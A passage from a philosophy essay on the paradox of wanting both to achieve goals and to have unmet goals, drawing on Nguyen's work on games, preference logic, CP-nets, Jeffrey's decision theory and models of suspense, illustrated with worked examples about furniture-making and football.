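He then separates two reasons for trying to win. An achievement player wants to win for its own sake or for something that follows from winning, such as money. A striving player takes on a temporary interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. At a board-game night, for example, nobody cares about green cardboard tokens until they learn that whoever collects the most will win. They try hard to collect them for an hour or two, then stop caring about them when the game ends.

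Nguyen cites his racquetball games with his wife as evidence that striving players exist. He tries as hard as he can to win each one, but he would dislike it if either of them won consistently. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably refuse because the lessons would spoil their games, whereas an achievement player should accept.

This is close to Bertram's position as a fan, except that Nguyen can affect the results. Suppose he and his wife are evenly matched and play 20 games. His chance of winning them all is less than one in a million, but if lessons raised his chance in each game to 95%, it would be about 36%. By refusing the lessons, he can keep it almost certain that he will sometimes lose, without ever losing a point on purpose. He still can't both win every game and lose one, but he can act on both desires, one when he plays and the other when he decides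 about lessons.

The wish to fail is more direct in what Nguyen calls stupid games, which are fun only if the players try to win but are most fun when they fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and the funniest moment is when they all fall on top of one another. A player who falls deliberately spoils the joke. She can hope to fall, but she can get the kind of fall she hopes for only by trying to stay up. While she plays, she is in much the same position as the boatbuilder, and people have no trouble understanding her.

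Games are weaker evidence that the player has a lasting desire for the goal itself. Nguyen describes a host who starts a game of charades to get awkward guests talking. If it makes them bicker, he can stop the game, and his interest in winning disappears. Kate's devotion to her husband continues even when it no longer serves a purpose. Rosa's attachment to the cabinet should presumably last longer than an interest in winning at charades, though it need not last as long as a marriage.

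### One move from victory

Suppose Vera is playing the best chess game she has had in months, without a clock, and sees that she can checkmate her opponent on her next move. She wants to win, but she would also like the game to go on. If she makes a harmless pawn move instead, and her opponent doesn't notice the danger, her goal of winning will stay unmet a little longer.

She would gain little by this, because if she can win whenever she likes and chooses not to, she is no longer struggling to win. The pawn move makes sense if she wants to have an unmet desire, but not if she wants a struggle.

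Vera might bring the struggle back by giving away her queen. Nguyen tells a story about a friend whose ten-year-old son was beating him at Monopoly. The boy enjoyed it so much that whenever his father was about to lose, the boy offered him cash so that he could bankrupt his father again. Nguyen thinks a player who was always ready to do this would have to worry about winning too quickly as well as losing, and would probably never feel gripped by a desperate struggle. To get the struggle she wants, she has to put that wish out of her mind and play as if winning were a final end. Nguyen calls this layered agency. She decides whether to play, and when to give up on a game that isn't working, based on her wish for a good game, but she chooses her moves based on her wish to win. On this view, Vera should checkmate her opponent and then suggest another game.

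But Nguyen explains why it is good to be a player who wants to win, and by the last move Vera has already had most of the benefit. Giving away her queen can't make the earlier struggle less absorbing. If this is her last game, she doesn't have to worry about forming a bad habit either.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) has a similar structure. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and he will pay her in the morning whether or not she later drinks it. Once she has the money, she has no reason to drink. If she realises this beforehand, it is hard to see how she can form the intention. Likewise, Vera's wish for a struggle gives her a reason to try to win, but no reason to win at the end. If she had known from the start that she would refuse to win, she could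 hardly have been trying to win.

Vera therefore needs some other reason to make the winning move. She may have come to want the win for itself during the game, as Kate came to want to be a surgeon. Or winning may be part of what she valued in the struggle. Hurka (2022) holds that a goal such as getting a ball into a hole is trivial in itself, but that meeting a difficult challenge can be a valuable achievement. Vera has not met the challenge until she wins, just as a competitor in Nietzsche's contest has not overcome resistance until she succeeds. Nguyen objects that if difficulty were the point of games, harder games would always be better, as long as people could still succeed at them. Easier games may have their own attractions, such as a feeling of power. Hurka's explanation still fits Vera's game, since she has been enjoying a hard fight.

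The wish to win shouldn't always guide a player's moves. *The opacity of play* (Nguyen, 2021), a reply to critics of Nguyen's book on games, describes players who mostly concentrate on winning but occasionally check whether everyone is enjoying the game. If exploiting a beginner's early mistake would ruin the beginner's evening, such a player can decide not to exploit it and then go back to playing hard. In effect, she has switched to a slightly different game. Vera could similarly point out the checkmate, offer to let her opponent take back his last move, and play on in earnest if he agrees. That would be generous at home but out of place in a tournament.

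The wish to win can also become too strong. Nguyen remembers quitting the computer game Civilization IV, cursing himself for the wasted hours, and immediately starting a new game. He considers this weakness of will, because he had adopted the goal of winning only for enjoyment and was no longer enjoying himself.

People are less free to protect a struggle when its goal matters for other reasons. Clara wouldn't refuse a tutor for her son to keep his exam result in doubt, and a surgeon who prolonged an operation because she found it absorbing would be dangerous. In such cases, the wish for something to strive for can reasonably influence which goals people take up, but not how well they pursue them.

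### Reasons to want something and reasons to have the want

Elijah Millgram argues that people can't acquire a real desire just because it would be useful. In an example of his that Nguyen discusses, a car salesman takes a pill that makes him enthusiastic about moonroofs so he can sell more of them. Later he loses his job and gets the chance to buy a car with discounted extras. Millgram thinks he won't pay for a moonroof, because he will remember why he took the pill. His reason was that it would be good to want a moonroof, not that it would be good to have one. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. On Millgram's view, the salesman never really wanted a moonroof, because a real desire would commit him to acting on it.

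If this holds in all such cases, a wish for something to strive for could never by itself give anyone a goal. It could at most make Rosa feel enthusiastic about cabinets. The desire described in the resolution of the striving paradox would still be possible, but a person couldn't satisfy it by reasoning from it to a new goal.

Nguyen replies that Millgram overlooks a third kind of reason. A person can have a reason to want something because it is desirable, because the desire is useful to have, or because acting on the desire is useful. The salesman needs only to have his desire, but a striving player has to act on hers, because otherwise there is no struggle. Her reason for wanting to win is therefore also a reason to try to win.

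This reply works for most of a game, but not for the winning move, when acting on the desire ends the struggle. Likewise, Rosa's wish for something to do gives her a reason to cut and glue the parts of the cabinet, but not to apply the last coat of varnish. She can finish it happily because she has other reasons to want it, such as its beauty or someone's need for a place to put their plates. The salesman's problem is that he sees nothing desirable in moonroofs. If a wish for something to strive for can lead people to take up one of the many goals they already have some reason to want, it doesn't have to make a worthless goal seem worthwhile.

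Nguyen argues that striving players really want to win and aren't just pretending. A con man who pretends to love a millionaire does whatever will get him the money, even if it harms the millionaire, whereas a striving player chooses her moves in order to win. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doesn't think this settles the matter, since someone could accept Nguyen's description of the player and still call her wish to win a pretence. Those who call the wish real and those who call it a pretence also both assume that players seal it off from the rest of their lives. Camp thinks players rarely do this. Even skilled and engaged players often keep thinking about their friendships, and one reason Camp hates Monopoly is that her ruthlessness in the game reveals something about her real character.

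Camp concludes that players really want to win, but that the boundary between the game and the rest of life is thin, so they often slip into caring about winning as achievement players do. This helps someone who needs to want her goals for themselves. But the thin boundary also means that Vera may be unable to forget how much she wants the game to continue. In that case, layered agency doesn't resolve the conflict, and she has to choose between her two wants.

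Jon Elster raised a related difficulty in *Sour Grapes* (1983), arguing that some states are essentially by-products of actions people take for other reasons. Someone who tries hard to be spontaneous, for example, is likely to fail. Anyone can deliberately acquire an unmet goal by resolving to do something nearly impossible, but wholehearted striving might be one of Elster's by-products, in which case a person couldn't bring it about just by aiming at it.

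Nguyen distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the first, people can't relax while reminding themselves to relax, but they can play cards in order to relax, as long as they put that purpose out of their minds. In the second, someone who loves another person for the sake of her own pleasure doesn't really love him, even if she forgets her motive. Wanting a cabinet for itself seems more like love. If Rosa's only reason for wanting it is that she needs something to strive for, she doesn't want it for itself, whether or not she thinks about the reason.

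Here Schmidtz's distinction is more useful than Nguyen's layers. Schmidtz treats having someone to love as a maieutic end, which people achieve by gradually coming to love particular people. Wanting this may explain why Kate accepted an invitation to dinner, but it isn't why she loves her husband. Similarly, a wish for something to strive for might explain why Rosa went to the timber yard, even if it isn't part of her reason for wanting the cabinet now.

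### Are there really two desires?

Senderowicz (2024), in *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, argues that the difference between wanting something and wanting to want it is sometimes "merely verbal". His argument covers only second-order desires that people reach by deliberation and have for their own sake. It excludes Frankfurt's psychotherapist, who wants to crave a drug as a means of understanding his patients. His main example is Jill, who wants to desire not to smoke. In outline, he argues as follows:

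1. Jill wants, for its own sake, to desire not to smoke, and she knows that she wants this.
2. She knows that only not smoking would satisfy the desire she wants to have.
3. She could want this desire for its own sake only if she thought that not smoking was good.
4. A rational person is moved to do what she thinks is good.
5. So Jill is moved not to smoke, which means that she already desires not to.

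Jill might still lack a spontaneous desire not to smoke. Senderowicz discusses Jane, who loves her husband but is no longer physically attracted to him and wishes she were. He thinks she would be motivated to take a harmless drug to restore the attraction, and that this motivation shows she already has a deliberative desire for intimacy with him.

If Senderowicz's argument is sound, the question is easy to answer for some strivers, because anyone who wants, for its own sake, to want to finish a cabinet already wants to finish it. But the argument makes the boatbuilder's case harder. He wants to have the desire to finish his boat, and he also wants that desire to go unmet. By the argument, he wants to finish the boat, yet he also wants never to finish it. If the two levels of desire differ only in words, he simply has contradictory wants about the boat, and the resolution only redescribes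 them.

But step 3 is doubtful. A man who envies his neighbours' passion for football might think it good in itself to care who wins on Saturday, without thinking it good for either team to win. And even if Jill can't have the second-order desire without the first-order one, it doesn't follow that they are the same desire. She could want not to smoke without asking herself whether she wanted to want it. Senderowicz himself points out that different states of affairs satisfy the two desires, since a person can desire something that doesn't happen.

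His argument also requires a particular thing that the person wants to want. As a teenager, Kate wanted to have some career, but this didn't mean she was already moved to become a surgeon. Rosa may want to have some new goal without yet wanting to make a desk. So even if Senderowicz is right about Jill, a general wish for goals can be distinct from every first-order desire.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that a first-order desire can give someone a reason to keep or change their own attitudes, as a second-order desire can. He is afraid of dogs and wants to avoid any that aren't secured, so he has a reason not to walk to work. If he lost his fear, he would stop avoiding them, so by the same means-end reasoning, the desire also gives him a reason not to get rid of the fear. Pruss thinks this is normal because wanting something usually helps a person get it, though he allows for exceptions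 such as joy, which may come most when people don't pursue it.

Rosa's desire to finish the cabinet can similarly give her a reason to keep wanting to finish it, because she probably won't finish it if she loses interest. A defender of the resolution therefore can't assume that anyone who tries to preserve a desire must have a separate second-order desire to do so. But this reasoning doesn't explain why Bertram wants to go on caring about football, since his caring doesn't help his team win. The reasons it identifies also always favour achieving the goal. Wanting to finish the cabinet gives Rosa a reason to keep that desire until the cabinet is done, but no reason to leave it unfinished or to want a desk afterwards.

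Rosa's wish for further goals might come from another first-order desire, such as a desire not to be bored. Pruss gives a similar example of someone who works to get rid of her desire to smoke because she doesn't want to die of lung cancer. Rosa's wish would then be second-order in content, but she would have it only as a means to satisfying a first-order desire. She could still want the cabinet for itself, just as Schmidtz loved to write while hoping for a university job.

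## Can one preference ranking represent both wants?

Economists and philosophers often describe what a person wants with a preference ranking, which orders possible worlds from better to worse. Suppose Rosa has three goals this year, to finish a table, a chair and a desk, and would also like to have some goal still open on 31 December. A complete ranking of the possible ways her year could end settles every conflict between her wants. But the ranking might not let anyone tell that she wants both to meet her goals and to have one still open.

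### Why finishing everything comes out best

On one natural reading, "Rosa wants each piece finished" means that each piece is better finished than unfinished, whatever happens to the other two. Write 1 for a finished piece and 0 for an unfinished one, in the order table, chair, desk, so that 010 is the world where she finishes only the chair. Then:

1. 110 is better than 010, because they differ only in the table.
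2. 111 is better than 110, because they differ only in the desk.
3. If 111 is better than 110 and 110 is better than 010, then 111 is better than 010. This is the principle of transitivity.

The same argument works for any other world, since it can be turned into 111 in at most three improvements. So 111 ranks above the other seven, and no world with an unfinished piece can be best.

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, call this kind of preference preferentially independent, because Rosa can say which state of the table she prefers without knowing about the chair or the desk. They point out that if someone has independent preferences about two things, the best outcome must have the better version of both. They were designing tools for tasks like recommending products, where this is usually welcome. It is a problem for Rosa, and calling her wish for an open goal second-order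 doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the level of a desire.

Giving up transitivity would hardly help Rosa. It would let her prefer finishing only the table to finishing everything, but she still couldn't prefer finishing two pieces to finishing all three, because those worlds differ in a single piece. People do sometimes have preferences that go round in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone who prefers one box of Christmas ornaments to a second for its red ball, the second to a third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. The best-known objection to such preferences is that a dealer could charge that person ten cents for each swap and keep the swaps going forever, though this assumes that the person will always pay something for a swap they prefer.

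Rosa therefore has to give up independence. She can still want each piece finished, as long as this doesn't mean preferring it finished whatever happens to the others.

### Four points for a goal and eight for an open one

Rosa might rank outcomes by giving 4 points to each finished piece and a flat 8 points to having at least one open goal. These numbers are only an illustration.

| On 31 December | Finished pieces | Open goal | Total |
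|---|---|---|---|
| None finished | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| One finished | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Two finished | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| All three finished | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| All three finished, new goal open | 12 | 8 | 20 |

If her goals are limited to the three pieces, Rosa does best by finishing two. This holds for any bonus above 4 points. With a bonus of 3, she would finish all three and accept having nothing left to do. She also gets the bonus only if she might still reach the unmet goal. If the desk burned and she couldn't replace the wood, the table and chair would earn her 8 points and no bonus.

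In the last row, she has finished all three pieces and wants to make a cabinet. This outcome is better than any she can reach with a fixed list of goals, and it agrees with the argument for 111. Once new goals are possible, whether she has an unmet goal can vary independently of whether she has finished the three pieces. If finishing each piece and having an unmet goal are each better than not, whatever the state of the others, the best world has all four.

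### Two furniture makers with the same ranking

Hugo makes the same three pieces. Like Rosa, he gives 4 points to each finished piece, but he takes off 8 if he finishes all three, because they won't all fit in his showroom. His totals for the first four rows are 0, 4, 8 and 4. Each is 8 points lower than Rosa's, so he ranks these worlds in the same order, with the same gaps between them. He would accept the same gambles as Rosa, even though he has no interest in having something left to strive for.

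Rosa and Hugo can be told apart only by considering cases where their desires change. Suppose each finishes everything and then takes up a new goal, such as making a cabinet. Rosa's total rises from 12 to 20, while Hugo's stays at 4, since an unfinished cabinet doesn't make room in his showroom. Or suppose each finishes the table and chair and then loses interest in the desk. Both totals are now 8, which for Hugo is still as good as any outcome, but for Rosa is no better than having finished nothing, because she no longer has an open goal.

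Rosa's rule is about whether she has an open goal, so it covers cases where she takes up Greek instead of building a cabinet, or starts a cabinet that she doesn't care about finishing. Copying her ranking without mentioning her desires would mean adding a clause about cabinets to Hugo's rule, then more clauses for these other cases, without end. Her second-order desire makes no difference to how she ranks the four worlds she began with, but it explains how she would rank many others.

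This only works if the description of each world includes what Rosa wants in it. Her second-order desire then adds points to the same total as her desires about furniture. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are just more desires, so they only add to the number of desires in conflict. That happens here, with 8 points against 4. The objection is serious if second-order desires are supposed to have special authority, as they are in Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict. But Rosa's second-order desire doesn't need authority over her desire to finish the desk, so it can compete like any other desire.

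Someone who ranks finishing two pieces highest may still want to finish a third, depending on how she arrived at that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, such as the cost or looks of a building design, from total preferences, which take everything into account. Rosa has a partial preference for finishing each piece and another for having something left to finish. Taking everything into account, she prefers the world where she finishes two. Someone who wanted a matching pair could have the same total preferences without any partial preference for finishing the third.

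Some economists use "preference" only for total preferences, and in that sense Rosa doesn't prefer to finish the last piece. If partial preferences count, both of her wants are in the model, but in the columns of the table rather than in the ranking. The columns have to contain numbers, or at least more information than an order. The encyclopedia cites a proof by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause that no rule can combine partial rankings into a complete and transitive total ranking while meeting four conditions that all seem plausible.

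Many logicians now use two-layer models, in which a list of priorities produces the ranking of worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), this lets them reason about why someone has a preference as well as what it is. A strict order of priorities would be too crude for Rosa. If having an open goal always came before any piece of furniture, she would rather finish nothing than finish everything. But keeping her reasons separate lets us work out what would happen if one disappeared. If she stopped caring about having an open goal, her totals would become 0, 4, 8 and 12. We couldn't work this out from her original ranking, because Hugo has the same ranking and would need a bigger showroom to make the same change. According to the same entry, some natural changes to a list of priorities, such as deletions, can't be fully represented as changes to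 the ranking.

### Other things being equal

When people say that something is better, they rarely mean that it is better whatever else happens. Boutilier and colleagues quote Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant a round table that was otherwise much the same as the square one in height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. Perhaps Rosa means only that it is better for each piece to be finished, other things being equal.

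Georg Henrik von Wright made this idea precise in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). If someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella in his sense, she must prefer the raincoat whether she has boots with both or with neither. She may still choose an umbrella with boots over a raincoat without them. But this doesn't help Rosa, because von Wright's condition requires her to prefer her table finished whatever the state of the chair and the desk. That is independence again, so finishing everything ranks highest.

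Van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007) give a more flexible version in *Everything else being equal*. They divide possible worlds into groups that agree about a chosen set of statements, and compare worlds only within a group. Von Wright held fixed simple facts that the preference didn't mention, such as whether the person has boots. In the newer logic, the set can also include compound statements, such as "at least one of the three pieces is unfinished".

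If this statement belongs to the set, Rosa can truthfully say that she prefers each piece finished, other things being equal. Suppose she has finished the chair but not the desk. Finishing the table still leaves her with something unfinished, so it adds 4 points. If she has finished both the chair and the desk, finishing the table leaves her with nothing unfinished. The worlds with and without the finished table are then in different groups, and her claim doesn't require her to compare them. She can therefore prefer two finished pieces to three without contradicting her claim about any one piece.

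Holding a thing fixed may look like a trick unless there is a reason for it. If Hansson had held fixed whether the table had corners, he could never have compared a round table with a square one. It would then have been trivially true that he preferred round tables, other things being equal, and also that he preferred square ones. A reasonable test is whether the person cares about the thing held fixed apart from what she is comparing. Rosa's open goal passes, because she would care about having one even if she had never thought of making a table. Hugo's showroom space passes too, because he cares about it apart from any particular piece. The test requires the two concerns to be separate, but neither has to be second-order.

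Van Benthem and colleagues also discuss a weaker reading, "other things being normal". Someone may prefer red wine to white and still choose white with fish, because fish is an exception to her general preference. Rosa might likewise prefer to finish whatever she is working on, with the last open goal as the exception. This describes her attitude well for most of the year, but it describes Bertram's fan less well, because he hopes for a win in every match, including the last of an unbeaten season. The logic also can't determine which conditions are normal, so whoever uses it has to decide.

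Conditional preference networks (CP-nets) represent the exceptions explicitly. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone dressing for the evening always prefers a black jacket and black trousers. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, because a white one would make the outfit too dull, and a white shirt if they differ, because a red one would make it too flashy. In the network, arrows run from the jacket and the trousers to the shirt, and a table lists which shirt colour she prefers for each combination of the two.

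For Rosa, one could draw arrows from the table and the chair to the desk. She always prefers to finish the table and the chair, and she prefers to finish the desk unless she has finished the other two. Her best world is then the one where only the desk is unfinished. But this singles out the desk, and she may not want to leave the desk in particular unfinished, just as Bertram doesn't want his team to lose on any particular Saturday.

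To treat the pieces alike, Rosa has to make her preference about each one depend on the other two, so the arrows run in circles. Her preferences are still consistent, though circular arrows can produce inconsistent ones. The three best worlds each have two finished pieces. The network doesn't determine how these three compare, or whether finishing every piece is better than finishing one. Unlike the simpler network, it represents her indecision about which piece to leave unfinished.

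### Wanting something as expecting it to be better

Rosa doesn't know how many pieces she will finish, so we can use the account on which wanting something means expecting more value if it happens than if it doesn't. The expected value is an average over possible worlds, weighted by their probability. This account combines two ideas that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes separately. Albert Brogan defined a good thing in 1919 as one that is better than its negation, and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey measured the value of a proposition by the average value of the worlds where it is true.

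Suppose Rosa is 50% likely to finish each piece, independently of the others, and won't find any new goals this year. If she finishes the table, she has a one in four chance of finishing neither of the others (12 points), a one in two chance of finishing one (16) and a one in four chance of finishing both (12), for an average of 14. If she doesn't finish the table, the corresponding totals are 8, 12 and 16, for an average of 12. So she wants to finish the table and, by the same reasoning, the chair and the desk.

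But she doesn't want to finish all three, because that would be worth 12 points, while the other seven worlds are equally likely and average 92/7, or about 13.1. She therefore wants each goal met and also wants some goal unmet. She can want both because wants of this kind don't obey agglomeration, the principle that wanting each of several things implies wanting all of them together.

The order of the worlds doesn't settle whether Rosa wants all her goals met. That also depends on how much better some worlds are than others, and how likely they are. Suppose the totals for none, one, two and three finished pieces were 0, 9, 10 and 9. The order would be the same as before, with two pieces at the top. But finishing all three would now be worth 9, against an average of about 8.1 for the other worlds, so Rosa would want to finish everything.

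Van Benthem and colleagues define several other ways to derive a preference between propositions from a ranking of worlds, and these give different results. On the strictest, Rosa prefers finishing the table only if every world where she finishes it is better than every world where she doesn't. That condition fails, since finishing only the table is worse than finishing the chair and the desk. On another, finishing the table is at least as good as not finishing it if, for every world where it is unfinished, there is one at least as good where it is finished. That condition holds, but so does the reverse, because there is a world worth 16 points where the table is finished and another where it isn't. By this rule, she is indifferent about whether she finishes each piece of furniture. Averages seem to capture her wants better than either rule.

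Averages also make her wants depend heavily on her prospects. If P is the probability that she finishes both the chair and the desk, then finishing the table is worth, on average,

4 − 8P

more than not finishing it. At the start of the year P is ¼ and the difference is 2. If her chance of finishing each of the others rises above about 71%, P is more than ½ and she stops wanting to finish the table. If she has already finished them, the difference is −4, and she wants to leave the table unfinished. This is the difficulty that Sam had with the last of her hundred resolutions.

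The problem is less serious for people with many goals. Suppose Rosa scores ten goals in the same way and is 90% likely to achieve each. For any one goal, the chance that she achieves the other nine is about 39%, so she still prefers meeting it to not meeting it, by about 0.9 points. Achieving all ten would be worth 40 points, while the other outcomes average about 41.9, so she also wants at least one goal to remain unmet.

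New goals make an even bigger difference. In the example with three pieces at 50% each, Rosa wants to finish all three if there is more than a one in seven chance that she would find a new goal as soon as she had finished everything. So if she is fairly confident of thinking of something else to do, she doesn't want any work left unfinished, even though having an open goal is worth twice as much to her as any piece of furniture.

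Another odd consequence of Jeffrey's theory is that someone who wants to be rich may stop wanting it once she knows that she is rich. She no longer gives any probability to worlds where she is poor, so she has nothing to compare being rich with. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preference logic, it is debatable whether such a person still wants to be rich. Although this consequence resembles Schopenhauer's claim that people stop wanting what they get, it results from how the theory measures wants and doesn't imply that anybody becomes bored.

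David Lewis argued against treating a desire for something as simply a belief that it would be good. If the strength of a rational person's desire must match the strength of her belief, he argued, this view leads to inconsistencies within decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because rational people revise desires and beliefs differently. Rosa's case is a rough illustration. When she learns that she has finished the chair and the desk, her desire for the table falls from 2 to −4, but she may be just as sure as before that a finished table is good. Several philosophers have replied to Lewis by describing the connection between desire and goodness differently.

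The expected-value account is best understood as describing what a person favours on balance. It doesn't fit Bertram's remark that he always wants his team to win. If he scored matches as Rosa scores furniture, with a bonus for at least one defeat, he would have to want a defeat on the last day of an unbeaten season. On a rival theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Bertram could then want his team to win on the last day as much as on any other, and also be disposed to feel some displeasure at the thought of a perfect season. This is closer to how fans talk, but it leaves open which result he would choose.

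### Preferences about preferences

The model so far represents Rosa's second-order desire as a fact about worlds that she cares about. Other theories represent preferences about preferences directly. Von Wright's language doesn't allow this, because the things a person compares in it can't be preferences. It can express that Rosa prefers not finishing all three pieces, but not that she prefers having an unsatisfied preference. The logician Sören Halldén's 1957 system had already allowed one preference to appear inside another.

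Jeffrey used this possibility in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). His example, as reported in Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (2025), is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to be someone who preferred abstaining. He can have both preferences at once. We could likewise say that Rosa prefers having some unsatisfied preference to having none. Jeffrey's approach distinguishes the levels of preference while still letting him assign values to all these propositions in the usual way. It doesn't remove Rosa's conflict, because finishing all three pieces still leaves her without an open goal unless she finds another.

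Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole preference rankings, for example from most to least moral. This suits the smoker, who would rather have a different ranking, but not Rosa, who is content with hers. A ranking of rankings can show that she would rather care about furniture than about nothing. But if she cares about the desk, her ranking is the same whether or not she finishes it, so a theory that compares only rankings can't express her wish for something unfinished. It would have to compare pairs, each consisting of what she wants and what happens.

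Halldén's later proposal, from 1980, has a similar limitation. In his thought experiment, a man prefers orange juice to grape juice, grape juice to water, and water to petrol. He is about to have brain surgery and can choose whether it will leave him unable to tell orange juice from grape juice or unable to tell water from petrol. He would obviously rather go on preferring water to petrol. Halldén concluded that the value of preferring one thing to another is the difference in value between the two things. This makes sense if preferences are useful because they help people get what is better. But it would make Rosa's desire to finish the desk valuable only because a finished desk is better than an unfinished one, not because the desire gives her something to do.

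Ji develops Halldén's idea into a theory about the value of choosing. Someone who chooses x from a menu A, which is the set of available options, gets the value

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v measures how good each option is according to the person's ideals and r(A) is a reference option on the same menu. Suppose someone thinks she should drink coffee instead of beer, and gives coffee 5 and beer 2. If her reference option is the beer, choosing coffee is worth 3, which Ji interprets as something like pride. If it is the coffee, choosing coffee is worth nothing and choosing beer is worth −3, which is more like guilt. If coffee is the only drink available, choosing it is worth nothing either way.

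Ji shows that as long as the menu stays the same, nobody can tell this kind of second-order preference from an ordinary one by observing choices. The value of the reference option is then a constant, so subtracting it from the value of every option doesn't change their order. Rosa and Hugo differ by a constant for a similar reason, but to tell them apart one has to vary what they want, not what they can choose. Ji argues that earlier writers doubted whether second-order preferences were worth studying partly because they considered only fixed choices, such as whether to smoke.

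When the menu does vary, the theory implies that a person can be better off without the best option, an idea strivers might like. Suppose someone is dividing money between himself and a stranger. He expects himself to be selfish, so he is proud to choose a fair division over one that favours him. A third division that gives each of them more than either of the first two would be the best outcome, but choosing it is too obvious to be proud of. If he cares enough about his pride, he may prefer not to have the third option.

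The mathematician whose colleague offers to tell her the answer is in a similar position. She might choose to work on her conjecture if the only alternative were a walk. But if the answer were in an envelope on her desk, she might leave it unopened and go for a walk, because working on the problem would feel pointless. These choices would violate a common principle of rational choice, that removing an option a person doesn't choose shouldn't change what she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives other apparent exceptions. For example, a guest who would have stayed for tea may leave if his host offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. A ranking can represent such choices only if it treats, for example, "working on the conjecture" and "working on it with the answer in reach" as different outcomes.

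But Ji's explanation of why the best option can do harm doesn't fit Rosa, who wants the problem to be hard rather than credit for refusing the answer. Ji also sets aside preferences about having desires, and defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. In his example, Amy might be upset because her husband deliberately leaves the dishes undone, or because he dislikes the job even though he does it willingly. Only the first complaint is about a preference in Ji's sense. Rosa's wish is more like the second, because it concerns what she wants as well as what she does.

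Other economists have studied preferences over menus for different reasons. David Kreps showed in 1979 how someone who is unsure of her future tastes can value having more options. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 model, someone may pay to have fewer, because resisting temptation takes effort. She might remove cake from tomorrow's menu even though she wouldn't eat it. Both theories can explain why people care about more than what they will end up choosing. But neither person wants a desire to remain unsatisfied. The first wants options so that she can satisfy her later desires, and the second wants to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

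Game theorists have gone further and built infinite hierarchies of preferences. In work by Larry Epstein and Tan Wang, and later by Alfredo Di Tillio, a player has preferences about bets on the facts, about bets on other players' preferences, and so on without end. These hierarchies show that a formal theory can keep every level distinct, which is more than Rosa needs. But their purpose is to describe what players think about one another, and a player can prefer to bet that her opponent is cautious without caring whether he is. They don't show how to represent somebody who values having an unmet goal.

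### A certain chance of winning

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, applied in the obvious way, can't account for Bertram's tentative wish for a particular probability of success. It values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, and that average can't exceed the value of the best prize. If a win is worth 10 to him and a defeat 3, a 60% chance of winning is worth 7.2, so under this theory he should prefer a certain win.

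Considering whole seasons doesn't change this. Suppose he scores three matches as Rosa scores her three pieces, ranking exactly two wins highest. He would then prefer two certain wins and a certain defeat to any lottery over seasons, unless every outcome of the lottery gave him exactly two wins. But he would strongly dislike a season whose results were settled in advance.

Making the probability itself uncertain, as Bertram thought it would have to be, doesn't help either. For a single match, it makes no difference to the calculation. If his team is equally likely to be a weak side with a 40% chance of winning or a strong one with an 80% chance, its overall chance is 60%. Over three matches, the uncertainty makes the seasons he least wants, all wins or all losses, more likely. The chance of winning all three is about 22% if he knows that the probability is 60% each time, and about 29% if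 he doesn't know which kind of team he has. The chance of losing all three rises from about 6% to 11%.

The solution is to count suspense as part of the outcome. If a win after a match in real doubt is worth 10, a defeat after such a match 3, and a win he knew about in advance 5, then an open match with a 60% chance of winning is worth 7.2, and he prefers it to the certain win. The best prize in this lottery is a win after real doubt, which is a different outcome from a win he knew about in advance, so he hasn't preferred a lottery to its best prize.

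Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica built a theory of this kind in "Suspense and Surprise" (2015). They measure suspense by how much a spectator's beliefs might change in the next moment, using the variance of those beliefs. If a single moment decides the match, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that his team wins. The variance is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 if the team has a 90% chance and zero if the result is certain. Suspense on this account depends on what the spectator believes, so a ranking that takes suspense into account has to count his beliefs among the facts about each world.

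It doesn't have to include a wish for defeats. Suppose a friend records the matches, secretly throws away the defeats and lets Bertram watch only the wins. For the first few weeks, he gets the best outcome every time. Eventually he would notice that his team never lost, and the friend would have to include some defeats to keep him guessing. If the defeats serve only that purpose, he wants suspense and not unmet desires. But if he found out early, while he was still enjoying every match, and complained that he should have been allowed to suffer the real defeats too, he wanted more than suspense.

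## Would idealising a person's preferences keep the two levels apart?

When Bertram stipulated that he was fully informed, he can't have meant that he knew every score in advance, because the matches would then have had no suspense for him. But several theories of what people really want, or of what is good for them, appeal to a version of the person who knows everything relevant.

Suppose someone has goals and also wants to have unmet goals. A procedure that replaces what she wants with what she would want if she were better informed could go wrong by discarding either her goals or her wish for unmet ones. It could also keep both but merge them into one score, from which nobody could recover either.

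### Why philosophers idealise

A man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin may want to drink it, even though it would be bad for him. Theories that define a person's good by what they want usually handle such cases by asking what he would want if he knew what was in the glass. Henry Sidgwick considered a theory of this kind in 1874. John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later developed others, which Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

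Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds conditions beyond knowing what is in the glass. The ideal self should know about all the lives open to the person and be able to understand this information. It should also have experienced each of those lives, because nobody can learn from a description of a film how watching it will affect them. Finally, it should be instrumentally rational, which means choosing suitable means to its ends.

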